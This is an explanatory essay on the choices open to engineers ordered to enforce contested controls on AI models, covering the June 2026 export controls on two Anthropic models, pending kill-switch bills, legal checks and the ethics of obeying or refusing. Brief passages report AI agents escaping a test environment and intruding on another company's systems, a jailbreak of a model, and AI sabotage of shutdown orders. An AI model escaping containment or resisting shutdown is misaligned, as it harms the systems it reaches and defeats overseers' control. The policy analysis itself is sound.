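# Refusal, whistleblowing and sabotage by engineers ordered to enforce contested controls on AI systems

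## The orders engineers may be given and the ways they can respond

A contested control on an AI system is a measure that restricts, shuts down, takes over or unlocks the system while people still dispute whether the measure is lawful or wise. Governments and company executives order these controls, but engineers usually carry them out. These engineers work at frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models), in the cloud data centres where the models run, and at the utilities that supply the electricity. An engineer who doubts an order can respond in several ways, from obeying with a written objection to secretly making sure it fails.

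An engineer on call at a frontier developer might get a phone call from her manager at six on a Friday evening, telling her to cut off every user of one of the company's models by seven. He says the legal team has a letter from a government department, something to do with national security. She has not seen the letter, and neither has he. He heard about it from a vice-president. She knows that hospitals and software firms use the model in their daily work and that some of them will need it tonight. She also knows that colleagues have worried for weeks about how well the model's safeguards hold. She has the credentials to do it, and it would take about ten minutes.

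*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a similar real case, in which a US government directive of June 2026 led Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, to withdraw two of them from all customers.

### Four kinds of order

The on-call engineer has been ordered to restrict access. Such an order limits who may use a model or what they may use it for, and it can apply to a country, a customer, a type of request or, as in this case, everyone. Companies sometimes enforce a narrow restriction more broadly than it requires. The June directive covered only foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, but the company had no way to sort users by nationality, so it cut off access for all of them.

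An order to shut down goes further than an order to cut off users, because it stops the model from running at all, so even the company's own staff can't use it. People who give orders in a hurry may fail to distinguish the two, so the engineer has good reason to ask which one her manager means. Perez notes that the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, lists four separate measures: stopping the model from producing output, terminating access, suspending one identified pattern of use, and shutting the system down.

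Engineers may be ordered to hand over control of a model's weights (the files of learned numbers that hold a trained model) or of the computers that run it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) discusses a 2025 federal bill that would let regulators request a company's code, data and weights.

Unlike a restriction, an order to remove safeguards makes the system do more. These safeguards are the training that teaches a model to decline dangerous requests, the filters around it, and the company's rules on use. Removing them may take less work than it sounds. Kwon and Casper report that developers often keep "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, for research. An engineer might therefore only have to give an outsider access to one of these.

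The orders also differ in how easily they can be undone, which an engineer with an hour to decide should consider. Anthropic had both models back in service by July 1, less than three weeks after the directive, but nobody can reliably retrieve a copy of the weights once it has left the company.

Who does the work depends on the workplace. Perez divides control over a running system among the firm that provides the model, the firm that deploys it, the cloud operator, the chip maker or its regulator, and the utility or data centre that controls the power. Applied to the four orders, that division looks roughly like this:

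| Order | AI lab | Cloud data centre | Grid control room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict access | An on-call engineer revokes keys, blocks accounts or adds a filter | A cloud engineer suspends the lab's account or closes network routes | No means of doing it: a power line cannot single out users |
| Shut down | An infrastructure engineer stops the servers that answer requests | Operations staff stop the machines or cut power to the racks | An operator disconnects the site, though backup generators may keep it running |
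| Hand over | An engineer with access to the weights copies them or grants credentials | Staff surrender disks and passwords, or let officials in to the machines | No direct part |
| Remove safeguards | Research engineers retrain the model or switch off its filters | Usually no part, since the lab controls its own model | No part |

Shutdown is the only order that can reach all three places. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) rates it as technically relatively straightforward for a system that stays inside data centres. Perez is less comfortable about shutting down AI agents, which are programs that use a model to take actions on other systems. If an engineer stops the model from answering, the agent's program may keep running elsewhere on instructions already issued. Cutting the power can corrupt the logs that investigators would need, and it doesn't undo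 messages the agent has already sent or orders it has already placed. The grid operator therefore has the least precise way to shut a system down, and probably knows the least about what the shutdown will do.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes technical control from institutional control. Technical control is the ability to monitor, constrain or stop a system. Institutional control belongs to people with the information, authority, independence and time to decide whether to use that ability. The on-call engineer at six on Friday has technical control but very little institutional control.

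### Seven ways to respond

An engineer's possible responses differ in whether she acts openly or in secret, and in whether she informs somebody or obstructs the order.

Compliance under protest means carrying out the order without obstruction and openly recording an objection to it. The engineer cuts off the users by seven and writes in the incident log that she asked to see the letter, did not get it, and thinks the order is a mistake. Companies do this too. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic announced the cut-off in June and disputed the grounds for it.

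In conscientious refusal, an engineer openly declines to carry out the order on moral or professional grounds. This blocks the order at least until her manager finds someone else with credentials. When the US Department of War pressed Anthropic to remove safeguards on certain uses, the company itself refused, saying it could not "in good conscience" agree. An engineer whose company has refused can carry on with her job, but one who refuses after her company has agreed must do so without its lawyers or money.

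Whistleblowing is an insider's disclosure of wrongdoing or danger to someone who may be able to act on it. An engineer can report internally to a hotline, a compliance officer or the board, or externally to a regulator, a legislator or an independent whistleblower office. Neither kind of report stops the order by itself. She can report anonymously and keep the report secret from her manager, but the recipient can still examine her allegations and decide that she is wrong.

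Engineers can protest publicly, for example in an open letter or an interview. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a letter asking AI companies to let staff speak about risks. People can join a public protest like this without giving their names, as six of the thirteen did by signing as "Anonymous".

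An engineer who resigns withdraws her labour, but she informs others only if she explains why she left. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount two choices made at Anthropic around September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned and accused the AI laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger leads the testing of the company's methods for keeping models to their intended aims. He said publicly that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for doing this with superintelligence, but he stayed in his job, where he could still see what happened next.

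Sabotage is secretly obstructing, delaying or disabling what one has been ordered to do or maintain. For example, an engineer might run a script she knows will fail and tell her manager there is a technical fault. Unlike an anonymous report, which conceals only who made it, sabotage conceals the act, so nobody knows there is a decision to overrule. People can use sabotage for any cause, and a colleague who thinks the model is dangerous might secretly break it after being ordered to keep it running.

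How a leak is classified can depend on its timing and content. If the engineer tells a newspaper about the order and her doubts about it, she has informed people who may be able to bring about a correction, so the leak counts as whistleblowing under the definition above, whether or not the law protects it. *A Right to Warn* says that staff considering such disclosures should first use an adequate anonymous process where one exists, and should remain free to go to the public where none does. If she tips off users at half past six so that they can copy what they need before the cut-off, she is using information to obstruct the order. If she sends out the weights, she has carried out a handover on her own authority.

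Working slowly can be sabotage, open refusal or good engineering. An engineer who stretches a ten-minute job to fifty-five minutes, hoping that the lawyers will change their minds, and blames the tooling is committing sabotage, even if she finishes on time. If she tells her manager that she won't start until someone reads her the letter, she is openly refusing on a stated condition, though the delay may be just as long. Some jobs should be done slowly. Perez points to process plants, where an abrupt stop can cause the release it is meant to prevent, so trained operators shut the plant down in sequence. A useful test is whether the engineer would tell her manager the real reason for the delay.

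An engineer whose company wants people to strip a model's safeguards may ask for other work. This is a mild form of conscientious refusal if she says that her reasons are moral. If she claims to be too busy, she deceives her manager about her motives but does not interfere with the task. How much either answer obstructs the work depends on how easily the company can replace her. A refusal by one of forty qualified engineers changes little, but a refusal or resignation by one of only two people who hold the credentials can halt the project.

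### Why insiders matter

The public and the government see little of what AI companies run for their own use. Kwon and Casper observe that when a model is released, users complain about it, researchers probe it and journalists write about it. A model that only employees can use gets none of this scrutiny, although it may run with weaker safeguards and wider permissions, such as the power to change code or launch training runs. Nuclear regulators, by contrast, keep inspectors on site. Even with the federal power to request weights, officials would need to know already which company to ask. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) recommends requiring companies to share test results and internal usage policies with selected outsiders, so that internal use is less hidden.

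An incident in the summer of 2026 suggests how much more insiders can see than outsiders. OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Perez, Hugging Face, which had a security team working on the intrusion, stopped it without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

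Insiders also miss things. OpenAI engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. Each engineer sees only part of what is happening. The engineer on call on Friday probably knows more about the model than the official who wrote the letter, but the official may have intelligence about an attack unknown to her. Her access is a stronger reason to take her warning seriously than to let her judgement settle the matter.

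The other reason insiders matter is that much of what worries them breaks no law, so prosecutors and regulators may never investigate it. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, give the example of a company whose routine test finds that its new model can, with some prompting, plan and carry out cyberattacks that would cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its own employees think are easy to get around, releases the model, and publicly misstates the test results. Bullock and Arnold think it highly uncertain whether this is illegal, though a prosecutor might secure a conviction after a disaster. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, give a more ordinary example, in which a company breaches its own safety policy by releasing a model but violates no existing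 law. Many whistleblower statutes cover only violations of law, so an engineer who reports such conduct may not be protected.

She could also lose her job. Most private-sector employment in the United States is at will, so the employer may dismiss a worker at any time, for any reason the law does not specifically forbid, or for no reason. The worker may quit just as freely, but that usually gives her less power than the employer's right to dismiss her.

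AI companies pay many engineers partly in shares or share options, which gives them more to lose if their jobs end. This equity vests, or becomes the worker's own, in instalments over several years, and an engineer who resigns or loses her job usually forfeits whatever has not yet vested. Even vested shares in a private company can be hard to sell, because there is no open market for them and the company often controls when staff may sell.

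Bullock and Arnold describe how OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, which barred them from criticising the company. Those who refused stood to lose their vested equity, shares they had already earned. The agreements had no end date and covered even facts already public. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left the company, declined to sign. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. OpenAI apologised after the news broke in 2024 and promised not to enforce the terms.

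## Checking who issued an order and whether it is lawful

An engineer with an hour to decide cannot settle whether an order is wise, and probably not whether it is lawful, but she can still learn a good deal about it. She should ask, roughly in this sequence, who issued the order, under what legal power, what exactly it covers, whether it binds the company or only makes a request, who inside the company may accept it, whether a court or agency can review it in time, and whether anyone can undo its effects. A bad answer to an early question makes the later ones pointless. For example, if nobody can show that a government department sent the order, she has no reason to study its scope.

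The early questions also catch fraud. Someone who wanted to take a competitor's service offline or get hold of a model's weights might phone a tired engineer on a Friday evening and cite national security.

### The letter and the power behind it

Anthropic received an order of this kind on June 12, 2026, when US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, telling him to block foreign nationals' access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026) relays a Reuters report on the letter. Lutnick said he was concerned that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models.

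Outsiders could confirm who had sent the letter only after the company had acted on it. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) broke the news in Fortune shortly after midnight, when the company had already switched both models off. On Saturday a US official confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). An engineer with a seven o'clock deadline can't wait for press confirmation, but she can ask to see the letter and ask whether a company lawyer has called the department on a number that did not come from the letter.

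The next thing to look for is the legal power behind the order, as distinct from a reason such as "something to do with national security". In June the power was export control, the rules under which the Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends certain goods or technology abroad. When Lutnick lifted the controls on June 30, he wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for exports of the two models, "including deemed export", as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes him. A deemed export happens when a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. The rules treat this as an export to that person's country, so an order about exports could shut out a Canadian researcher working in San Francisco.

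It is less clear whether the department used this power properly. Many customers only send questions to a model over the internet and never receive a copy, so it isn't obvious what the company has exported to them. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that four members of the House of Representatives, from both parties, wrote to Lutnick demanding the legal basis for the controls. Representative Lori Trahan criticized the controls, complaining of "No law. No process. No oversight." Dean Ball, the main author of the administration's 2025 AI plan, said that the government's approval requirements changed constantly and were secret even from the administration.

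Members of Congress had to write to ask for the answer, so an engineer could not have been expected to find it on Friday night. But she can check whether the power cited roughly fits the action. Export rules give a plausible basis for cutting off foreigners' access, but they would be a very odd basis for handing a model's weights to an official or switching off its safeguards. If a manager cited them for either of those, she would have good reason to stop and ask for a lawyer.

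### What the order covers and whether it binds

Lutnick's order covered two models and one class of people, but Anthropic couldn't sort users by nationality, so it cut off everyone. The engineer who disabled American customers that evening was carrying out the company's method of complying, which went well beyond the government's demand. It helps to find out whether an instruction comes from the order itself or from the company's method, because a manager can't narrow a government order but can often narrow how the company meets it. The engineer may be the person who knows how to do that. She might know, for example, that some business customers have already verified their staff's nationalities. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers to consider whether they need internal controls for establishing users'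 nationality. A company that built them could obey a similar order without shutting out all its customers.

Officials may first request an action and later order it. Before the controls, senior officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily. Lau and colleagues trace their concern to Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, who had reportedly told the Treasury Secretary about a jailbreak (a way of getting a model past its safeguards) in Fable 5. Amodei refused. He argued that the potential jailbreak was narrow, did not defeat the safeguards in general, and did not justify withdrawing the models so broadly. The administration then imposed the controls and Anthropic complied.

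OpenAI, by contrast, agreed at the end of the month to a White House request to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to a small set of vetted American organisations, although it had not planned any restriction. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this a departure from the company's preferred method in a leaked memo.

An OpenAI engineer who disliked that restriction could not have objected that the government had exceeded its powers, because the government had only asked. A company may generally restrict its own product, subject to its contracts, so she would have been objecting to a business decision. Managers in a hurry tend to say "the government has ordered this" whether it has issued an order or only made a request. An engineer can tell the two apart by asking what would happen if the company refused. If it would face a fine or prosecution, there should be a document and a statute. If the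 White House would only be annoyed, the company can refuse, though doing so may harm its business or lead to an actual order, which Anthropic received soon after it refused a request.

### Who may accept the order, and what happens afterwards

A department addresses its orders to a company, and only a few people can commit the company to a response. The June 12 letter went to the chief executive, and the June 30 letter went to Tom Brown, the chief compute officer. Hearing about a letter doesn't give a vice-president, or the manager she tells, the same authority. The on-call engineer should ask for the name of the officer who accepted the order and for a written instruction, even if it is only a line in the incident log. If an official contacts her directly or arrives at the data centre with a document, she should send him to the legal team before touching anything, because accepting a government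 order on the company's behalf is almost certainly outside her job.

Legal review was slower than the order. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology firm, sued the federal government, arguing that the restrictions did "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its developers in Canada. But the controls ended through negotiation. White House officials at first wanted Anthropic to guarantee that nobody could bypass the safeguards on any of its frontier models, which security experts thought might be impossible. On June 26, after two weeks of talks, the Commerce Department let roughly 100 vetted companies, federal agencies and national laboratories use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew all the controls on June 30. By then Anthropic had added a safeguard that blocked the original jailbreak. Lutnick kept the right to reopen the matter if the company failed to meet its commitments.

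The controls therefore lasted eighteen days, but the engineer had only one evening to act, so she could not have expected a judge to rule first. It may still have mattered to her that somebody could sue. Legion, a customer, had its own lawyers and its own injury to plead, so it could bring a case whether or not anyone at Anthropic objected. Less depends on the engineer when people outside the company know about an order and can challenge it than when the order is secret.

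The last check is whether the effects can be reversed. Anthropic announced on June 30 that it would begin restoring access the next day, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces. Access was easy to restore, but a small firm that had built its product on the model had still lost eighteen days, and Legion told the court that this threatened its existence. An engineer who reports that an order is "reversible" should say whether she means that access can be restored or that the harm to customers can be undone, because the people deciding may be thinking only about the servers.

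None of these answers would have given an Anthropic engineer a reason to treat the June order as void. A real department had sent it, citing a real body of law, and the head of the company had accepted it while publicly disputing its grounds. The doubts were about how far the law extended, and only a court or Congress could resolve them.

### The Pentagon's demand to drop limits

These checks are less reassuring in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, where the government wanted fewer restrictions on a model. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that the dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. After the government refused to accept any restrictions and Anthropic would not drop them, the Pentagon designated the company a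 supply-chain risk, a label that marks a supplier as a danger to the government's own systems and can shut it out of defence work.

The sender was never in doubt here, but the type of power was different. A designation punishes or excludes a supplier, but does not instruct anybody to retrain a model or switch off a filter. If Anthropic had given in, the order to remove the limits would have reached its engineers from their own managers, under a contract their company had chosen to sign. An engineer would then have needed to ask whether her company could lawfully supply the unrestricted model and whether the customer's intended use was lawful, rather than whether the government was allowed to order the change. She could have done very little to check the intended use, since the military does not usually tell a supplier's staff what it is planning.

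In June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that requires agencies to end contracts with vendors that repeatedly limit lawful government use of their tools. Lau and colleagues note that many readers took this to be aimed at Anthropic. They add that the National Security Agency reportedly kept its access to the company's Mythos model under an existing waiver, even as another part of the government treated the company as a risk. The memorandum makes no exception for lawful uses that a supplier considers dangerous or wrong, and Anthropic objected largely to uses of that kind.

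Two courts have since reached opposite results. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

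The two decisions do not flatly contradict each other, because they concern separate designations under separate statutes. The California court examined the government's motive and found that it was punishing the company for what it had said. The appeals court's majority focused on what the company could do to a model the military relied on. A government may have a genuine worry about a supplier and also want to punish it.

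For an engineer, the split is mostly a reason to distrust any quick certainty that a government demand is illegal, or that it is obviously lawful. The judges had full written arguments and months to read them, and they still disagreed, even within a single panel of three.

The effects also look harder to reverse than they did in June. Restoring access to a model puts most users back where they were. If a company removes a model's safeguards for a customer, it can retrain or filter the model again later, but it can't undo what the customer did in the meantime. If the model runs on the customer's own machines, the company may not be able to restore the safeguards at all. A mistaken order to remove limits can therefore do more harm than a mistaken order to restrict access, and it deserves more checking before anyone carries it out.

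### The powers now before Congress

In June, officials used export rules to control an AI model that had alarmed them. Several members of Congress want powers written specifically for controlling AI models, which would make some of the checks easier. Two bills in the U.S. House of Representatives date from July 23, 2026. The *AI Kill Switch Act* is from Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. The longer *FRONTIER Act* is from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, the Democrat who had complained about the June controls. It would set up audits and incident reporting as well as a power to suspend models.

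| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, section 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | The Secretary of Homeland Security, through the federal cybersecurity agency CISA | The Secretary of Commerce |
| On what ground | A "covered incident" has happened, such as loss of control, or unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million of damage | An "imminent catastrophic risk": a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, from one incident |
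| Who must obey | Companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a very costly model | The developer, its affiliates, and anyone else who knows of the order and acts together with them |
| How fast | No fixed number of hours; the company must confirm "as soon as practicable" that it has acted | On delivery to the developer, on a timetable set in the order |
| First appeal | A petition within 48 hours; the Secretary has five days, and silence counts as refusal | A request for a hearing within 10 days; the Secretary has 30 days to decide |
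| Court review | Federal appeals court in Washington, on a petition within 60 days | Federal district court in Washington, normally only after a final order |
| Penalties | Up to $20 million a day for the company | Up to $10 million a day for anyone bound; for wilful violation, up to $1 million and 10 years in prison |

Neither appeal pauses the order by itself, so under both bills the company would have to comply first and argue afterwards, unless a court stepped in. The company's own staff would still carry out the order. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* points out that Homeland Security would get no direct access to developers' servers, so an official could not shut a system down if the engineers declined to.

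The FRONTIER Act would help an engineer most with the first few checks. Every order would have to name the developer and the model, describe the dangerous activity, list the restrictions, set a timetable and state the conditions for lifting the order. An engineer who had the document could compare it with her instructions line by line. Federal officials, including the President, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only under Section 8, and any other order on that ground would be unenforceable. This rule might not have stopped the June controls. If the government imposed them because foreign intelligence officers could exploit the models, it could say that it was acting on a different ground.

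She would have more trouble with judicial review. The Secretary could start with a provisional order, which is based on a preliminary judgement and lasts up to 45 days, and could skip advance notice if the danger seemed too close to allow it. The Secretary would have to show adequate evidence for the order at a hearing, but until a final order replaced it, a court could hear only a claim that the power itself was unconstitutional. The June controls lasted eighteen days, and a provisional order of that length could end without a judge considering whether the facts supported it.

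The Secretary would have to publish final orders but not provisional ones, although Congress would get a copy within three days. So an engineer could not look up a provisional order on a government website to see if it was real. She would depend on the company to show it to her, at the stage when the order is newest and least tested.

She could personally face the prison term, which applies to any person who wilfully violates an order or induces someone else to. An engineer who knew of an order and secretly kept a suspended model running would be taking a serious risk. The bill is less clear about an engineer who openly tells her manager that she will not switch the model off. The order forbids the company to keep using the model, and it's arguable whether she violates it by standing aside while a colleague switches the model off. The bill also prevents anyone from challenging the validity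 of a final order in enforcement proceedings, so "the order was wrong" would probably not work as a defence. That argument would belong in the company's own lawsuit.

The Kill Switch Act punishes only companies, and only with fines. But its list of covered incidents begins with sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut a system down. Anadolu Agency, in its explainer, takes this to mean sabotage by the AI system. The wording isn't limited to that, although the bill's other kinds of incident all concern what the technology does. An engineer who faked a technical fault to keep a model online might therefore create a covered incident. Her company would have to report it within 15 days of finding out, and the government would have a new ground for an emergency order. Whether an open refusal counts as "interference" is uncertain. The instruction also has to be lawful, and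 she could not tell at the start whether it was.

The same list excludes incidents that occur during structured testing. In a case like the Hugging Face intrusion, a lawyer could argue that the exclusion applied throughout, or that it stopped applying once OpenAI's agents had escaped from the test environment. Staff who received a shutdown order during such an incident would probably hear both arguments.

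Neither the Kill Switch Act nor section 8 of the FRONTIER Act mentions staff who object to an order. The House's annual defence bill includes a Pentagon programme for reporting AI incidents, with protections for whistleblowers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Those protections would help people who report a problem, but may not cover those who refuse an instruction.

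Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed a third measure, the AI Emergency Button Act. It would require anyone selling an advanced model in the United States to build in a kill switch, but Kennedy says the company would decide whether to use it. An engineer told to press it would have no government order to inspect. She would instead have to ask which executive may decide and on what evidence, and a badly run company might not have settled those questions before the emergency.

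None of the three has advanced far. On September 16, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which any single senator can block, and Rand Paul of Kentucky objected. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports Paul's worry that an open-ended rule would reach search engines and medical software. Paul offered a committee to study the risks instead, which Kennedy rejected as another delay. The Senate could still take up the bill in the ordinary way. On September 15, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators expected none of the AI bills to advance.

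The Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) and the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) were still in committee in the House in late summer, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), respectively. In mid-September, WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* listed both as under consideration, with the House about to leave until after the midterm elections. If a manager cites either bill as the authority for an order, an engineer should ask whether it has been enacted.

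### What an engineer can verify, and when to trust the lawyers

The on-call engineer has time to ask questions before her deadline without delaying anything. She can confirm that a document exists and find out who signed it, when, to whom it is addressed, and which officer approved it. She can also check which legal power it cites and which models and users it names, and compare all this with what her manager told her. She is the person in the company best placed to judge what will break when she cuts off access, whether a narrower measure is possible, and how long it would take to reverse. The lawyers may not know any of this unless she tells them.

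An engineer can't verify whether the government has intelligence that justifies the order, or whether a court will uphold it. Sometimes she can't read the order either, because it contains secrets or because the company restricts who sees it. She can then ask a lawyer who has read it to confirm briefly in writing which department issued it, when, and under what legal power, which models and users it covers, and whether the company must comply or has chosen to.

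An engineer can reasonably rely on that answer when the lawyer has seen the document itself, knows what the technical effects will be, and is answering the question the engineer asked. Relying on it is more reasonable still when the step is easy to reverse and the company has shown that it will contest orders it thinks are wrong. Anthropic complied in June while disputing the government's grounds, so its staff had some evidence that the legal team was not approving orders without scrutiny. An engineer in that position who insisted on working out export law herself would probably take too long and reach a worse answer than the lawyers.

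An engineer should not rely on a manager's assurance that "Legal is fine with it" if the manager has not spoken to a lawyer. She should also be more careful if nobody will name the legal power behind the order, if the step is permanent, or if the company stands to gain from complying, as it might from a large government contract. A lawyer may have approved the order in general without knowing that her method of carrying it out goes further. She can catch this fairly common mistake by describing in one sentence exactly what she is about to do and asking the lawyer to confirm it.

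She also needs to remember that the company's lawyers act for the company. They can tell her that it has decided to comply and that they think the order looks valid, but they may not be free to advise her about her own position. Her interests and the company's can quickly conflict if something goes wrong. The company might face a fine it can easily afford while she faces a criminal charge. If an order carries personal penalties, or if she is thinking of refusing it, she should speak to her own lawyer. She is unlikely to find one between six and seven on a Friday evening, so engineers with this kind of access would do well to have a lawyer's name and number beforehand.

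## Deciding whether to comply or refuse

By half past six on Friday, the on-call engineer may have read the letter and heard from a company lawyer and still think that cutting everyone off is a mistake. She now has to carry out the order or refuse it. Philosophers have mostly discussed this choice in the cases of soldiers, jailers and executioners, who also carry out other people's decisions.

### The case for compliance

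The argument for obeying has three premises: a lawful authority exists to settle disagreements about what to do, the engineer sees only part of the facts, and safety controls work only if staff apply them even when they disagree. If all three are true, the engineer should carry out the order and argue about it afterwards.

Authority matters because people who know a model well can still disagree about whether it is too dangerous to run. If everyone with credentials acted on their own view, one engineer might shut it down and the next might restart it. Renzo (2025), in *Fighting Unjust Wars*, argues that no authority could coordinate people who disagree about justice if each person's duty to obey depended on agreeing with the order. He concludes that people have a duty to obey even a mistaken order from a legitimate state acting in good faith, though other duties can outweigh that one. They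 should obey until they have good grounds for thinking the authority is mistaken and are confident enough about it, and only then may they weigh those other duties. They should look harder for a mistake when the authority seems prone to error and the possible injustice is serious.

Estlund (2007), in *On Following Orders in an Unjust War*, describes a jailer guarding an embezzler whom a court sentenced to 20 years for taking $1,000. The jailer believes that anything over five years is indefensible, and he could easily let the man escape in year six. Estlund thinks the jailer should keep him locked up, because a fair court has already considered the sentence and the jailer is not entitled to replace its judgement with his own. An engineer who accepts that officials may restrict a dangerous model, but thinks the cut-off they chose is much too broad, is in a similar position.

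Both arguments depend on how the authority reached its decision. Estlund's jailer has to obey only if the court made an honest and competent attempt to get the answer right. If a town jailed people by a popular vote that ignored whether they were guilty, he would have no duty to obey. The June controls on Anthropic's models fall between these cases, because officials were responding to a specific concern but members of Congress saw no proper process behind the order. An engineer therefore probably has a reason to comply, though a weaker one than a court's verdict gives a jailer.

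Renzo also thinks obedience is hardest to justify when the people it harms are not subject to the authority. A wrongly convicted citizen may have some duty to accept the court's decision, but people in another country have no such duty. The June controls cut off developers in Canada, who had no say in American export policy. Losing access to a model is a much smaller injury than the wartime killings Renzo has in mind, so this gives the engineer reason to check the order more carefully but is hardly enough on its own to justify refusing.

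If the government has only made a request, the engineer's duty to obey comes from her employment contract. *Promises and Following Orders* (2013) argues that a promise to obey never obliges anyone to do something immoral. Renzo agrees that a promise to do what one knows is seriously wrong creates no obligation, but he thinks that a promise made in good faith counts until something outweighs it. In his example, someone promises to turn on a friend's garden irrigation and then realises that the switch will electrocute the neighbour, which outweighs the promise. On either view, an engineer who knows that her script will kill someone must not run it, but the two views differ when she only suspects that something is wrong.

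An engineer's partial knowledge is a better reason to defer on some questions than on others. She can't judge secret intelligence, but she may know which hospital is relying on the model tonight. Estlund leaves room for an exception when a jailer has seen for himself that the convict is innocent, but thinks the jailer should first offer his evidence and contest the order. An engineer with first-hand knowledge should do the same, because if she obeys in silence, the people deciding never learn what she knows.

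Engineers who have spent years building a model will tend to find reasons to keep it running, and many of them own shares in the company. A shutdown procedure that waits for all of them to agree could therefore fail in an emergency. But engineers who always obey will also remove safeguards or hand over the model's weights when ordered to. The need for reliable controls is therefore a stronger reason to obey orders to restrict or stop a system than orders to unlock it or give it away.

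Estlund has since asked Renzo why anyone should need extra confidence before refusing an order if obeying it would help bring about the collapse of civilisation. Renzo replies that an order might also be necessary to prevent such a collapse, and that an authority could not prevent it if people stopped obeying whenever they had some reason to fear harm. *Between Traditionalism and Revisionism* (2023) objects that neither philosopher adequately separates the wrongful orders that bind people from those that don't. Neither of them tells an engineer with half an hour left how confident she has to be before refusing.

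### The case for refusal

An order does not remove the responsibility of the person who carries it out. The charter of the Nuremberg tribunal, which tried Nazi leaders after the Second World War, ruled out superior orders as a defence, though judges could treat them as a reason for a lighter sentence. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, allows the defence only for someone who had a legal duty to obey, did not know that the order was unlawful, and received an order that was not manifestly unlawful. These rules concern atrocities, which are far more serious than cutting off customers. But even Estlund, who defends a duty to obey some unjust orders, says that following orders does not justify an act unless the orders come from a process that is genuinely trying to act justly.

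How much responsibility she bears depends on her part in the wrong. Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, offer a formula for working this out, which they developed partly from medical aid work in conflict zones. In a later précis, Lepora and Goodin (2017) define complicity as a secondary contribution, causal or potentially causal, to a wrong that someone else commits. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, Joseph Reagle's summary of the book, gives the formula as:

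blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

A person's responsibility depends on how freely she acts and whether she knows that she is contributing and that the act is wrong. Badness is how bad the main wrong is. Contribution depends on how central her part is, how close it comes to the harm, and whether anyone can reverse it, among other things. Shared purpose is how far she wants what the wrongdoer wants. Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, but because responsibility is a multiplier, a person forced to help at gunpoint has zero responsibility and so bears no blame. She still bears some if she dislikes the plan but knowingly helps with it without being forced.

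An engineer threatened with dismissal probably still chooses freely, though less freely than she would without the threat. She also can't avoid blame by asking no questions. *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce*, which applies the theory to fertility medicine, explains that culpable ignorance counts as well as knowledge. Reagle's summary treats consultants who customise and install a database for an oppressive regime as joint wrongdoers, not just accomplices, so an engineer who retrains a model for an illegitimate purpose could be a joint wrongdoer too.

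Lepora and Goodin accept that contributing to a wrong can be the right choice if it is the only way to achieve a greater good, but they insist that the contribution remains wrong in itself. An engineer who complies to stay close to a dangerous system may be choosing well, but she should still count the harm she helps to cause.

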